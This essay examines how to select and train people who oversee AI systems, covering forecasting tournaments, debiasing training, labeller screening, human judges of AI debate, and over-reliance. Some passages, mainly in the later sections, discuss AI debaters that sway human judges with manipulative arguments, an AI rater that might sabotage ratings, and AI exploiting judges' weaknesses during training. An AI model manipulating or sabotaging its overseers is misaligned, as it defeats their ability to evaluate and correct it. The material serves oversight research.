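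Interviews may predict the quality of a grave decision much less well than they predict everyday performance. According to Cucina and Hayes, supervisors' ratings and work simulations correlate at only 0.35, even after correction. For a rough estimate, suppose that everyday ratings correlate just as weakly with the quality of a grave decision, and that an interview score predicts the decision only through whatever makes people good at everyday work. The interview's correlation with the decision would then be 0.42 × 0.35, or about 0.15, and hiring the top tenth would improve the expected quality of the decision by 0.26 standard deviations instead of 0.74.

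The true figure could be higher, because a test may measure something that matters more in a crisis than in everyday work. It could also be negative, because supervisors may reward deference, as the astronauts' colleagues seem to have done. A release officer who twice delays a launch over a problem that turns out to be harmless might get a poor rating.

Developers could collect a better criterion by asking outside experts to grade the reasoning behind each approval, much as METR reviewed Anthropic's report. But a study needs about 85 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3, and the industry probably has fewer release officers than that.

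## Experiments on training judgment

Researchers can study training before the industry employs 85 release officers by recruiting volunteers, training a randomly chosen group of them and comparing that group's judgments with those of the rest. It is harder to show that a gain lasts or carries over to decisions the trainees never practiced.

### How to score a forecast

The largest of these experiments took place inside a forecasting tournament. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for US intelligence agencies, had five university teams compete to give the most accurate probabilities for world events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. The winning team ran experiments on its own forecasters. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports the results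 for the first two years, which covered 199 questions.

They measured accuracy with the *Brier score*. For each possible outcome, they subtracted 1 from the forecaster's probability if the outcome happened, or 0 if it didn't, and squared the result. The score is the sum of these squares. If a forecaster gives an event a 90% chance and it happens, the score is (0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.02. If it doesn't happen, the score is (0.9 − 0)² + (0.1 − 1)² = 1.62. A perfect score is 0, the worst is 2, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.5.

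Under this scoring rule, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely expects a score of 0.42 from reporting 70% and 0.60 from reporting 100%.

### Forty-five minutes of training

In the first year, 1,593 people gave forecasts directly, in nine randomly assigned groups. Some took about 45 minutes of training in probability, which taught them to start from how often similar events had happened before, average several estimates and watch for overconfidence. Some worked alone, and others shared information and criticism in online teams of up to 25. In the second year, the researchers put the 60 best performers from the first, roughly the top 2%, in five elite teams and called their members *superforecasters*.

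The table gives average Brier scores in the second year, for questions that stayed open at least a month.

| Group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Team, untrained | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Team, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

In the middle weeks, training lowered the scores of people working alone by about 8%, from 0.39 to 0.36. Lower scores are better, so this is a real but small gain. On a yes-or-no question, someone who always gave a 56% probability to the outcome that happened would score 0.39. Someone who gave it 58% would score 0.36, and someone who gave it 69% would score 0.19, which is what superforecasters scored.

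The benefit of the short training course lasted through forecasting seasons of eight to ten months, although people could reopen the material whenever they liked. Trained forecasters who worked alone did 6% to 12% better than untrained ones in all four years of the tournament.

Working in ordinary teams improved accuracy more than training did. Mellers and colleagues found that people who commented more within their teams were somewhat more accurate, and credited the gain to sharing news and explaining forecasts. But the table shows the accuracy of individual members, not of a panel's joint verdict. Members who read the same articles may each improve while their errors become more alike, which matters a great deal if a developer relies on several people to sign off.

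Training can also worsen forecasters' scores when an unlikely event happens. One question asked whether a confrontation in the South or East China Sea would kill a civilian by the end of 2011. The best forecasters started near the base rate of 20% and went lower as the weeks passed. Then a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored worse on this question, averaging 1.44 compared with 1.31 for untrained people working alone. This doesn't show that the training was bad, since events with a 15% chance should happen 15% of the time and a single outcome can reveal little about a forecaster.

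### How long the best stayed ahead

Superforecasters beat every other group by a wide margin in their second year. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that they maintained their accuracy for two years in a row. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, about 70% of superforecasters kept that status from one year to the next, and forecasters' accuracy had a correlation of 0.65 between one year and the next.

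A correlation of 0.65 is high compared with nearly everything in personnel selection. It still implies that an exceptional lead should normally shrink by about a third the following year, because part of it was luck. Mellers and colleagues found no such shrinkage. The superforecasters may have made up for the lost luck because they were now working with each other and working much harder. They made 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 for members of ordinary teams. The researchers left none of the top 60 in ordinary teams for comparison, so we can't tell how much of the advantage came from picking the right people and how much from what happened to them afterwards.

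Past accuracy takes months to measure, so a shorter test would be useful. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* describes one that takes an hour and explains 75% of the variance in forecasters' accuracy. Two-thirds of superforecasters scored above the 75th percentile, so a developer using that cutoff would have turned away a third of the known best performers. The test could still be a good way to choose among hundreds of labellers. It probably predicts forecasting accuracy so well partly because it includes real forecasting questions, and it may predict other kinds of judgment less well.

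### A dispute about late forecasts

The ordinary Brier score starts counting only when a person makes a first forecast, so people can improve their scores just by waiting for more news. *Individual foresight* (Schuler, Murmann and colleagues, 2025) reanalyzed all four years of the tournament, with 9,694 forecasters and 498 questions, using a score that counts every day from when a question opens. A missing forecast counts as an even guess, and later days weigh more because the question should be getting easier. On a 100-day question, the last ten days make up about 19% of the score and the first ten about 1%.

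On this measure, probability training and ordinary teams had no detectable benefit. Only the elite teams kept a large advantage. Schuler and colleagues suggest that the time spent taking a course and organizing a team delays people's forecasts.

Mellers and colleagues had also worried about timing, but they found that the benefits of training and teaming remained after they adjusted for when people first forecast and how often they updated. Both results could be right, because trained people may have made better forecasts but lost points on the new score for the days they missed.

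The more relevant score depends on the overseer's job. A release officer who waits a week for better evidence has usually done nothing wrong, so the ordinary score seems fair. An engineer watching an agent delete files can't wait, so the reanalysis is a reason not to expect much from a short course for that job.

Schuler and colleagues also found that personality and thinking style were very weakly related to accuracy on any of the scores, and concluded that the best guide to a person's foresight is their past foresight. Range restriction may partly explain the weak relationships, since *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) describes 743 of the forecasters as above average in intelligence and political knowledge. But a shortlist of overseers would be at least as narrow a group, so choosing among them by past foresight still seems right.

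### What short questions leave out

Unlike most tests of judgment, forecasting produces many answers that can later be checked against events. The average participant answered 48 questions in the first year and 65 in the second, and got a score for each. This kind of feedback is one of the conditions for trustworthy intuition, and release officers hardly ever get it.

The questions stayed open for only 102 days on average, though. People could also revise their answers at any time, whereas a decision to release a model's weights can't be reversed once they are public.

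Scoring also works badly for rare disasters. Suppose each release carries a 1% risk of catastrophe, and one officer correctly says 1% every time while another says 0.1%. Whenever there is no catastrophe, the second officer gets a slightly better Brier score. Twenty such releases would most likely pass without a catastrophe, so the officer who understates the risk tenfold would usually finish ahead. The Brier score favors the accurate officer on average, but only because of the few cases in which a catastrophe happens.

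There is a little evidence on longer forecasts. In 1988 and 1997 Philip Tetlock asked specialists and generalists to predict events up to 25 years away, and the last forecasts could be checked in 2022. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, found that specialists did better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons but not at predicting changes to borders. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* gives specialists 0.97 and generalists 0.89 for the 25-year nuclear questions, on the accuracy index from the polygraph example.

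Those figures are very high, partly because many of the questions were easy. Forecasters needed no special insight to see that Pakistan was more likely than Ireland to build a nuclear bomb. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that their samples were small, their measure of expertise was crude and forecasters had little time to think. The study makes it hard to argue that long-range forecasting is always hopeless, but it provides little evidence about who would be good at forecasting something new.

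A 2022 tournament on threats to humanity, with 169 superforecasters and subject experts, is closer to the overseer's problem. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the two groups were about equally accurate overall, but both greatly underestimated AI progress. Across four benchmarks, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the progress that occurred, and experts gave 24.6%. For a gold-medal performance by AI at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, the figures were 2.3% and 8.6%.

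The results on the four AI benchmarks are a bad sign for anyone who hopes that general forecasting skill will carry over to AI, although the benchmarks are not independent tests, since one wrong assumption about the pace of progress would spoil the forecasts for all of them. Forecasts that start from past frequencies work poorly when the rate of change is rising. The institute also found no correlation between people's accuracy on the short-term questions and their views on long-term risk, so a developer can't settle a dispute about catastrophe by comparing the two sides' Brier scores.

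A developer could still usefully ask everyone involved in a release to write down probabilities for events whose outcomes will soon be known, such as outside testers getting around a particular safeguard within 60 days. The questions would need precise wording because vague ones are hard to score, which Open Philanthropy found to be a common problem with old long-range forecasts. After two years, the developer would know which of its overseers were overconfident about safeguards, but it would know less about how well they judge catastrophes.

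### Games and videos against bias

In two experiments reported in *Debiasing Decisions*, Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015) tried to train people out of specific errors. People either watched a 30-minute video or played a computer game for about an hour. The video and the game both explained three biases and how to counter them. The game also put players in situations that tended to bring out the biases, then told them how biased their choices had been.

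One experiment covered confirmation bias (looking for evidence that supports one's existing beliefs), the belief that one is less biased than other people, and the habit of blaming behavior on character when circumstances explain it. The other covered anchoring on the first number one sees, judging probability by resemblance to a typical case, and assuming that others think as one does. Participants took tests of these biases before training, right after, and 8 or 12 weeks later. The table shows how much their bias scores fell, with figures from City, University of London's *Video games improve decision making*.

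| Experiment | Game, right after | Game, at follow-up | Video, right after | Video, at follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation bias, bias blind spot, blaming character | 46% | 35% | 19% | 20% |
| Anchoring, resemblance, projecting one's own views | 32% | 24% | 25% | 19% |

The effects lasted surprisingly well. But there was no untrained group, so some of the improvement could have come from taking similar tests three times. Repeated testing can't explain why the game did better than the video in both experiments, since both groups took the same tests. Personal feedback and practice more likely explain the difference. Also, a 35% lower score on a bias test doesn't mean 35% fewer bad decisions.

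### The racing team that should have withdrawn

Skeptics have long argued that such training only teaches people to spot a bias when something reminds them to look for it. Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge tested this in *Debiasing Training Transfers to Improve Decision Making in the Field* (2019). They offered the game to graduate business students in Paris and separately gave them a case to solve in one of their regular courses, without telling them that the two were connected.

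The case was a disguised version of the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*. The head of a car racing team has to decide whether to race on a cold day with an engine that has sometimes failed. One graph shows the temperatures at which it failed, with no apparent pattern. A second graph shows the races without a failure. Only a student who compares the two can see that failure is almost certain in the cold. The payoffs make racing look attractive, so a student who wants to race has a reason to stop after the first graph.

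Of the 182 students who had played the game, 58.8% chose to race, compared with 72.2% of the 108 who hadn't yet played. That is a drop of 13.4 percentage points, or about 19%, though the abstract gives the reduction as 29%. Those who had played were also less confident in their choices.

The result is encouraging, because the case looked nothing like the game and reading two awkward graphs together is close to what a reviewer of a risk report has to do. There are several reasons to be careful with it:

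- The students picked their own training dates, so the groups may have differed from the start. Trained students did score higher on a short test of reflective thinking, although the training might have caused that. Adjusting for this and for grades didn't remove the effect.
- When Sellier and colleagues compared only the 50 students who trained within a day of the case, the gap grew to 36 points. This is some evidence against self-selection, but with so few students the size of the gap means little.
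- Among the 57 students who had trained 43 to 52 days earlier, 63.2% chose to race. That is 9 points below the untrained group, with a standard error of about 8, so it could easily be chance. The study shows an effect mostly within 11 days of training.
- It was still a classroom exercise in which nobody lost an engine, and most of the trained students got it wrong.

PsyPost's *Rewiring decision making* notes that the finding rests on a single field experiment and needs replication in other areas. In a 2021 review, Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet found only about a dozen studies that tested whether bias training lasts or transfers, and considered the evidence insufficient to expect that training would greatly improve real-life decisions. Their assessment still seems fair. The game takes only an hour, so a developer might reasonably give it to overseers anyway, as long as it doesn't treat completing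 the game as proof of sound judgment.

### Practicing for surprise

Unlike the forecasters and business students, pilots facing a sudden fault often don't have time to think, and they usually train for faults that they know are coming. *Training Pilots for Unexpected Events* (Landman et al., 2018) tested whether less predictable training would help. Twenty pilots practiced handling control problems in a simulator of an unfamiliar aircraft, half with predictable problems and half with varied, less predictable ones. The second group did better in a later surprise scenario that required them to apply what they had learned.

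This supports varying an overseer's drills, much as NASA's instructors disrupted different parts of a control loop. But it is only one small study. With ten people in each group, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least about 1.3 standard deviations, which is a very large effect. The pilots also took the test in a simulator, where people expect trouble.

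*Stress-exposure training* prepares people for the feeling of pressure. Trainees learn how stress affects people, practice ways of coping, and then do the task under gradually increasing pressure. Saunders and colleagues (1996) pooled 37 studies of a closely related method and found a correlation of about 0.30 between having the training and performing well under stress. The effect on reducing performance anxiety was larger, at about 0.51. The training calms people more than it improves their performance, so a developer shouldn't treat an overseer's composure in a drill as a measure of their skill.

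Driskell, Johnston and Salas (2001) then tested whether the benefit depended on the conditions of practice. In a laboratory experiment, it carried over to a kind of stress and a task that were new to the trainees. The stressors were things like noise and time pressure. It is less clear that the training would help someone under pressure from a chief executive waiting for a signature, because the executive can punish a refusal.

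### Training crews to speak up

In December 1978, a United Airlines jet circled near Portland, Oregon, while the captain dealt with a landing gear problem. The jet ran out of fuel and crashed, killing ten people. Other crew members knew that fuel was getting low but didn't warn the captain forcefully enough. Accidents like this led airlines to develop *crew resource management*, which trains crews to share information, divide up work and challenge a superior who is making a mistake. Hospitals later adopted it.

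O'Connor and colleagues (2008) pooled 16 evaluations of this training and found large effects on attitudes and behavior and a medium effect on knowledge. In a 2014 meta-analysis of 20 studies in acute medical care, O'Dea and colleagues found large effects on behavior (1.25 standard deviations) and knowledge (1.05), but only a small one on attitudes (0.22). The results for attitudes differ between the two analyses, and the medical effect on behavior looks too large to expect from every course. Observers who know what a course taught may rate trainees generously when they see them doing it.

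Neither analysis could establish that the training prevents crashes or harm to patients. Airline crashes are so rare that an effect on them is hard to detect. Hospitals have many more bad outcomes to count, so the lack of good evidence there is more disappointing.

This training is attractive to an AI developer because it trains people as a group. It could teach a junior evaluator to repeat, more bluntly, that a test ran on the wrong version of the model. But it wouldn't remove the fear of consequences that helped keep officers quiet in the Fort Hood case.

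### From the trained task to real work

The table sorts these results by how far the benefit reached.

| Training | On the trained task | On a new task | In real work months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability training | Scores 6% to 12% better over seasons of eight to ten months, but no gain on a time-weighted score | Little evidence beyond new questions of the same kind | Not shown |
| Bias game | Bias 24% to 35% lower after 8 or 12 weeks | 59% chose wrongly instead of 72%, mostly within 11 days | Not shown |
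| Unpredictable simulator scenarios | Better handling of a surprise, in one study of 20 pilots | Not shown | Not shown |
| Stress-exposure training | Moderately better performance under stress | Some carryover in the laboratory | Not shown |
| Crew resource management | Large gains in behavior and usually in knowledge | Varies with the course | Better teamwork in some studies, but no clear effect on accidents or patient harm |

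The last column is nearly empty partly because such studies are expensive and partly because the outcomes that matter are rare or hard to score. An AI developer could fill in some of it for labellers by training a random half of them, slipping items with known answers into both groups' normal work six months later, and comparing the error rates. For release officers, it would have to settle for planting errors in mock reports, which would at least show whether they still check the second graph without a reminder.

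## Experiments with people judging AI systems

Labellers are the only AI overseers developers have hired in large numbers, so there is more evidence about how to select them than about how to select any other group. Researchers have also recruited members of the public to judge arguments between AI systems or to check an AI's work. Nothing serious depends on these volunteers' answers, but experimenters can at least check whether they are correct.

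### How OpenAI screened its labellers

OpenAI's *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reports that the contractor Scale mixed benchmark questions into freelancers' ordinary work and kept an estimate of how well each person did on them. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) compares how often labellers and researchers preferred the same one of two summaries, where guessing would give 50% agreement. Labellers agreed with researchers about 73% of the time. Researchers agreed with each other about 65% of the time on the hardest pairs, 80% on the easiest, and 95% when they had discussed the pairs.

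If each pair has a right answer and people err independently, two people who are each right 84% of the time will agree about 73% of the time (0.84² + 0.16²), so 73% agreement doesn't necessarily mean careless work. But agreement is a doubtful substitute for accuracy. The researchers' 95% agreement could mean that discussion exposed mistakes, or that one person persuaded the other. Leaving out the labellers who agreed least with the researchers didn't help either.

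For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI gave candidates a fuller test. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes four criteria:

- agreement with researchers about which texts were sensitive
- agreement with researchers about which answers were better
- the quality of the candidate's own answers to delicate requests, on a scale from 1 to 7
- the topics and cultural groups for which the candidate felt able to recognize sensitive speech

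The soft cutoffs were 75% for agreement and 6 out of 7 for the written answers, but OpenAI made the final choice subjectively. *Decoding Alignment* (2025) adds that the project used about 40 contractors. Three-quarters were under 35, and 90% had an undergraduate or master's education.

The test was a work sample, which is one of the better selection methods for ordinary jobs, but it was scored against the researchers' opinions. A candidate who noticed a harm that the researchers had missed would lose marks. The screening also didn't visibly make labellers more consistent. Those who passed agreed with each other about 73% of the time, compared with about 77% in a separate group that OpenAI hired without a screening test. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) describes other projects that picked the labellers with the highest agreement as "super raters". If the standard is agreement with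 researchers, this favours people who share the researchers' blind spots even more strongly.

Developers now also pay specialists, such as doctors and programmers, to judge answers in their own fields, but have published little about how they choose them. *Decoding Alignment* found no further information about labellers for GPT-4 or the work that followed it.

### Judging a debate between two AIs

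Experimenters usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single AI argues for an assigned answer that is wrong about half the time. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka et al., 2025) screened 650 people to find 68 judges, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with skeptical ones. The judges decided whether claims about the disease were true, questioned either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o consultant over three rounds, and then decided again.

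*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger experiment with a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5. The experiment involved 507 people and ten unfamiliar scientific and technological topics. About half the judges started with a false general belief about their topic. The table shows how often judges were right before and after each procedure.

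| Judges | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Rahman and colleagues, skeptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| Carro and colleagues, all judges | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |

Debate helped in both experiments, and consultancy on the whole did not. The debate judges in the newer experiment gained 16 points, but they started below 50%, so they could have gained almost 9 points by dropping their false beliefs and guessing. They finished about 9 points ahead of the consultancy judges, but chance could easily produce that gap because, judging from the percentages, the groups had only about 92 and 80 people.

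Surprisingly, mainstream judges did worse after hearing a single advisor, while skeptics did better. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant once Rahman and colleagues modeled it together with the type of procedure. Still, the result does not support the idea that people with sensible views on a subject are safe from a one-sided argument about it.

Even the best of these results would be poor for a release decision. A labeller who is right 70% of the time can still be useful, because errors in thousands of labels partly cancel out if they don't all point the same way. An approver makes only one decision, so there are no others to offset a mistake.

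Panels improved accuracy somewhat. When Carro and colleagues combined judges' separate verdicts by a vote weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Discussion among the judges didn't help, as accuracy was 63.0% before they talked and 62.2% afterwards. So a developer with a panel of overseers should probably collect their verdicts before they meet. But voting can't help much when the judges are weak. If three people are each right 61% of the time and err independently, their majority is right only about 66% of the time.

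### Checking an AI's work with AI help

Another approach is to give people an AI assistant. For the Google DeepMind paper *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people check the accuracy of 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini model. People working alone were right 75.1% of the time, and an AI rater with a search engine was right 87.7% of the time.

But the AI rater was much less accurate when its confidence was low. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence by the agreement among the valid runs. On the 280 sentences where confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of people was right 71.3% of the time. Using people's votes for those sentences and the AI's ratings for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

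Jain and colleagues then tested nine ways of showing people the AI's work on the uncertain sentences. Showing its search results and quotations from sources, without its reasoning or verdict, worked best. With that help, overall accuracy reached 91.3%.

Under this arrangement, nobody checks the other 1,638 sentences, which the AI rated confidently. The reported figures imply that it rated about 125 of them wrongly, roughly three-quarters of all the errors that remain. This is a serious weakness, because an overseer would very much want to catch an AI's confident mistakes. A developer could at least measure the problem by also having people check a random sample of the confident ratings.

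When the researchers returned to the same pool of raters, unaided accuracy had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. The researchers attribute this to practice, though some of the weaker raters may have dropped out. The evidence no longer helped these more experienced raters, and seeing the AI's full output, with its verdict and confidence, made them less accurate than when they worked alone. So a developer would need to retest its tools as its overseers improve.

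*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports more discouraging results from two experiments. In the first, 192 people answered questions on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language, before and after a conversation with GPT-3.5. Their accuracy rose from about 55% to 71%. The AI alone was right 75% of the time, so they would have done better to accept all its answers.

In the second experiment, 106 freelancers each worked through 48 such questions. They saw GPT-4's answer to each question, which was again right 75% of the time, and spent about 20 minutes per question researching online. Their final accuracy was 74%. Those who also got a checklist written by GPT-4 scored 73%.

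These results are typical. Both papers cite a review of 106 experiments, which found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Combinations did better when the person was more accurate than the AI, and Jain and colleagues succeeded by finding the sentences on which people were more accurate.

### Whether some people judge better

In the freelancers' experiment, scores had a standard deviation of 4 to 6 percentage points. If every freelancer had a 74% chance of getting each of the 48 questions right, luck alone would produce a standard deviation of about 6 points. So the scores are no evidence that some freelancers were better at the task than others. Perhaps most of them deferred to GPT-4, since people who always defer get identical scores.

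Medical, legal and language experience didn't significantly predict the freelancers' results, although a freelancer with some legal experience is not a specialist in the law of evidence. In the first experiment, accuracy correlated with scores on a numeracy test (0.25) and a logical reasoning test (0.15), but neither correlation held up in fuller analyses. Each person answered only four questions, far too few to measure anyone's ability well. Forecasting tournaments, which had far more answers to score, found large and lasting differences between people.

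A judge's confidence may be more useful than their background. Carro and colleagues found that judgments after a debate were right 61.3% of the time overall, but 75% of the time when the judge reported confidence of at least 85 out of 100. Only 27.6% of judgments met that threshold. Even then the judges were overconfident, since they should have been right at least 85% of the time.

Rahman and colleagues found the same overconfidence, and it was worse after consultancy. Their judges' Brier scores were 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. These seem to use the version of the score that runs from 0 to 1, on which always reporting 50% scores 0.25. If so, judges who had heard one advisor scored worse than they would have by always reporting 50%.

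### Deferring to the AI

*Over-reliance* means accepting an AI's output when a person would have done better without it. It is hard to prevent with warnings. Jain and colleagues told raters in several places that the AI's output could mislead them, yet raters who saw its verdict along with its reasoning or confidence still did worse than unaided raters when the verdict was wrong. The freelancers who researched GPT-4's answers online became more confident in those answers even when the answers were wrong.

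Money didn't help much either. In their first experiment, Recchia and colleagues told a random half of participants about a possible £6 bonus for good questioning, which made no significant difference. In the second, they offered a later group of freelancers $15 per correct answer. Those without the AI's checklist scored 74%, the same as the earlier group without that bonus. This comparison wasn't randomized, but $15 per correct answer is a fairly strong incentive.

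Some earlier studies found that people rely less on an AI if they must commit to a judgment before seeing its advice. Doing so may help a little, but everyone in both of Recchia and colleagues' experiments did it, and many still deferred to the AI. Changing what people see is more promising. Showing them evidence without a verdict improved their accuracy when the AI was right (79.3%, compared with 71.3% unaided) and didn't reduce it when the AI was wrong (64.0%, compared with 61.5%). In the GPT-3.5 experiment, showing people arguments for both answers made them more accurate when the AI was wrong but didn't significantly improve their overall accuracy.

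There is less evidence on training. Jain and colleagues cite work suggesting that teams do better after people learn the AI's strengths and weaknesses. But in their own study, practiced raters were the group that the AI's verdicts harmed overall, so skill at the task doesn't seem to protect people from over-reliance.

The problem is probably worse for someone supervising an AI agent, which may ask for approval many times during a task. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. None of the accuracy figures above come from people supervising agents.

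### Rare faults after long runs of correct work

People miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare, which psychologists call the *low-prevalence effect*. In a 2005 experiment, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had people search for tools in pictures resembling luggage X-rays. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. More generally, *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) notes that people get worse at detecting signals as the signals get rarer and as they spend longer watching.

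*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports a similar result with AI agents. Some of the agents' work contained silent defects, which had no obvious signs. People resolved 12 of 24 silent defects immediately after a task that had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The samples are small, but the results suggest that one success can undo most of the vigilance a failure creates.

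People who missed a defect were often highly confident, and seeing the results of the previous round didn't correct this. Those who found one tended to take longer and pause more. Physiological measurements varied too much between people to indicate good oversight in general, so a developer couldn't use them to choose or monitor its engineers.

Wolfe and colleagues then tested remedies in experiments published in 2007. They found that when targets are rare, people become more willing to decide that nothing is there, although they see no less well. Several attempts to change this failed, but interrupting the search with short bursts of practice worked. During the practice, targets were common and people got full feedback. Afterwards, people kept missing fewer targets even though targets were rare again and the feedback had stopped.

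Another option is to plant faults in the real work, but this takes many faults. If an engineer approves 1,000 harmless actions a week, a developer would have to plant about 111 faults to make one action in ten faulty. Short practice bursts at the start of a shift would take less work. Both methods work partly by making people more willing to report a fault, so they also lead to more false alarms.

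Planted items also have to look like the real ones. In 2019, OpenAI's benchmark questions were at first indistinguishable from ordinary work, but they became distinguishable as training changed the AI. A developer that reuses last year's planted faults may be testing only whether its engineers recognize them.

### Being persuaded by a fluent argument

In 140 of Rahman and colleagues' consultancy sessions, a judge who started with the right answer faced an AI arguing for the wrong one. The judge gave up the right answer in 51% of these sessions. When the judge started with the wrong answer and the AI argued for the right one, the judge switched in 75% of sessions, so the AI persuaded judges more often when it was right.

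Style still affects verdicts in a debate, even though the other side can answer. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people read AI-written debates about which of two suspects was guilty in a detective story. In most versions, the researchers had rewritten one side's arguments to take advantage of a bias, by making them longer, adding jargon or fallacies, or exploiting first impressions. The rewriting moved verdicts toward that side by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The researchers kept only rewrites that had swayed at least one of six AI judges, so ordinary variation in style might have less effect.

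Everyone did a practice round with immediate feedback and could earn 50 cents for a correct verdict. The effect remained despite these precautions. They may have reduced it, but there was no group without them for comparison.

Recognizing the manipulation might help judges resist it. The 30% of judges who correctly identified the manipulated side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others. But the researchers asked about bias only after the verdict, so some judges may have called an argument biased because they had already rejected it. An experiment that trained a random half of the judges to spot manipulation would test whether recognizing it helps.

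Judges were also right more often when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first (63%, compared with 41%). That side always spoke first in the same two stories and second in the other two. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to speaking order, but the stories in which that side spoke first may have been easier.

Among the 242 people who explained their verdicts, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. This too is only a correlation, and some stories may have had clearer physical evidence than others. A developer could still test a form that makes overseers list the evidence for each claim before they decide, since the test would cost almost nothing.

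### Work that no human can check

Voudouris and colleagues accept that human judgment has weaknesses like these and conclude that alignment is largely a human problem. Social norms and institutions make it tolerably safe for people to delegate work to each other, but these norms and institutions don't constrain an AI in the same way, and AI systems fail in ways that people don't expect. The researchers therefore propose amplifying human judgment so that it stays reliable as AI systems do more than people can follow. AISI, the UK institute behind the paper, treats this as a design problem. It aims to combine raters' self-knowledge, their numbers, discussion and AI assistance so that the trained model turns out well despite the raters' limits.

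Jain and colleagues also want to combine people with AI rather than replace them, partly because an AI under training would find it harder to exploit the weaknesses of two different kinds of judge. Human values also change, so somebody has to keep asking people what they want. Finally, an AI rater might sabotage the ratings. People can too, but institutions have much more experience guarding against dishonest people.

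One objection to selecting judges is that no test can find a person able to judge work beyond human ability. AI judges already do better than people on some of these tasks. Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o judges human-like profiles, and after a debate these judges were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for people. Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed an earlier experiment in which people with AI help had done better than either people or AI alone. They found that the people with AI help had probably succeeded partly because they knew things the AI didn't, an advantage that shrinks with each new model.

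Better procedures may only delay the problem. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) compared four kinds of oversight in games between AI systems. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that debate did best for a given gap in ability between overseer and overseen system, but success rates for all four fell as the overseen system grew stronger. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that human approval of hard-to-supervise research doesn't indicate that the research is correct, and that debate may not solve this because nobody has a good way to combine pieces of evidence that share the same errors.

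One reply is that a judge can judge an answer without being able to produce it, because an opposing AI can point out the flaws. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), an extra round of rebuttal let a weakened judge nearly match the accuracy of a stronger judge that saw one fewer round. Those judges were AI models, however. Carro and colleagues found that debate helped people but mostly failed to help weaker AI models, so results from one kind of judge may be weak evidence about the other.

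Another reply is that people can still check much advanced work, as when they test a new drug they couldn't have invented. But *Can we safely automate alignment research* argues that evaluation is harder for the parts of alignment research that resemble philosophy or forecasting, and that people have a worse record there. A release decision involves both kinds of evaluation. An overseer can rerun a test of whether a safeguard works, but can't run an experiment that would settle whether a much more capable model would behave the same way.

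The argument from values is the hardest to dismiss, because an AI can't be right about what people want if no person would endorse its answer on reflection. Even if an AI could predict a committee's verdicts accurately, the developer would still have to convene the committee sometimes to check the predictions.

An overseer who can't follow a case can also say so and withhold approval. This may be the most useful thing a person can do when no one can understand the work, and people probably differ in their willingness to do it. The experiments provide almost no information about that willingness, because most required judges to choose between two answers, and Jain and colleagues counted "Can't confidently assess" as a wrong answer.

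## Readiness criteria that could be defended for AI overseers

European Union law already sets a readiness criterion for some AI overseers. Article 26 of the AI Act requires organizations that use a "high-risk" AI system to assign its oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority". High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants, score borrowers or help run critical infrastructure.

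Article 14 puts a matching duty on the companies that supply these systems. They must design a system so that its overseer can understand its limits, notice when it behaves oddly, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it. They must also help the overseer stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on AI. That may not achieve much, since warnings about over-reliance did little for the raters in Google DeepMind's experiments. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on a street camera to a database, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. (The Act allows some exceptions for police and border authorities.)

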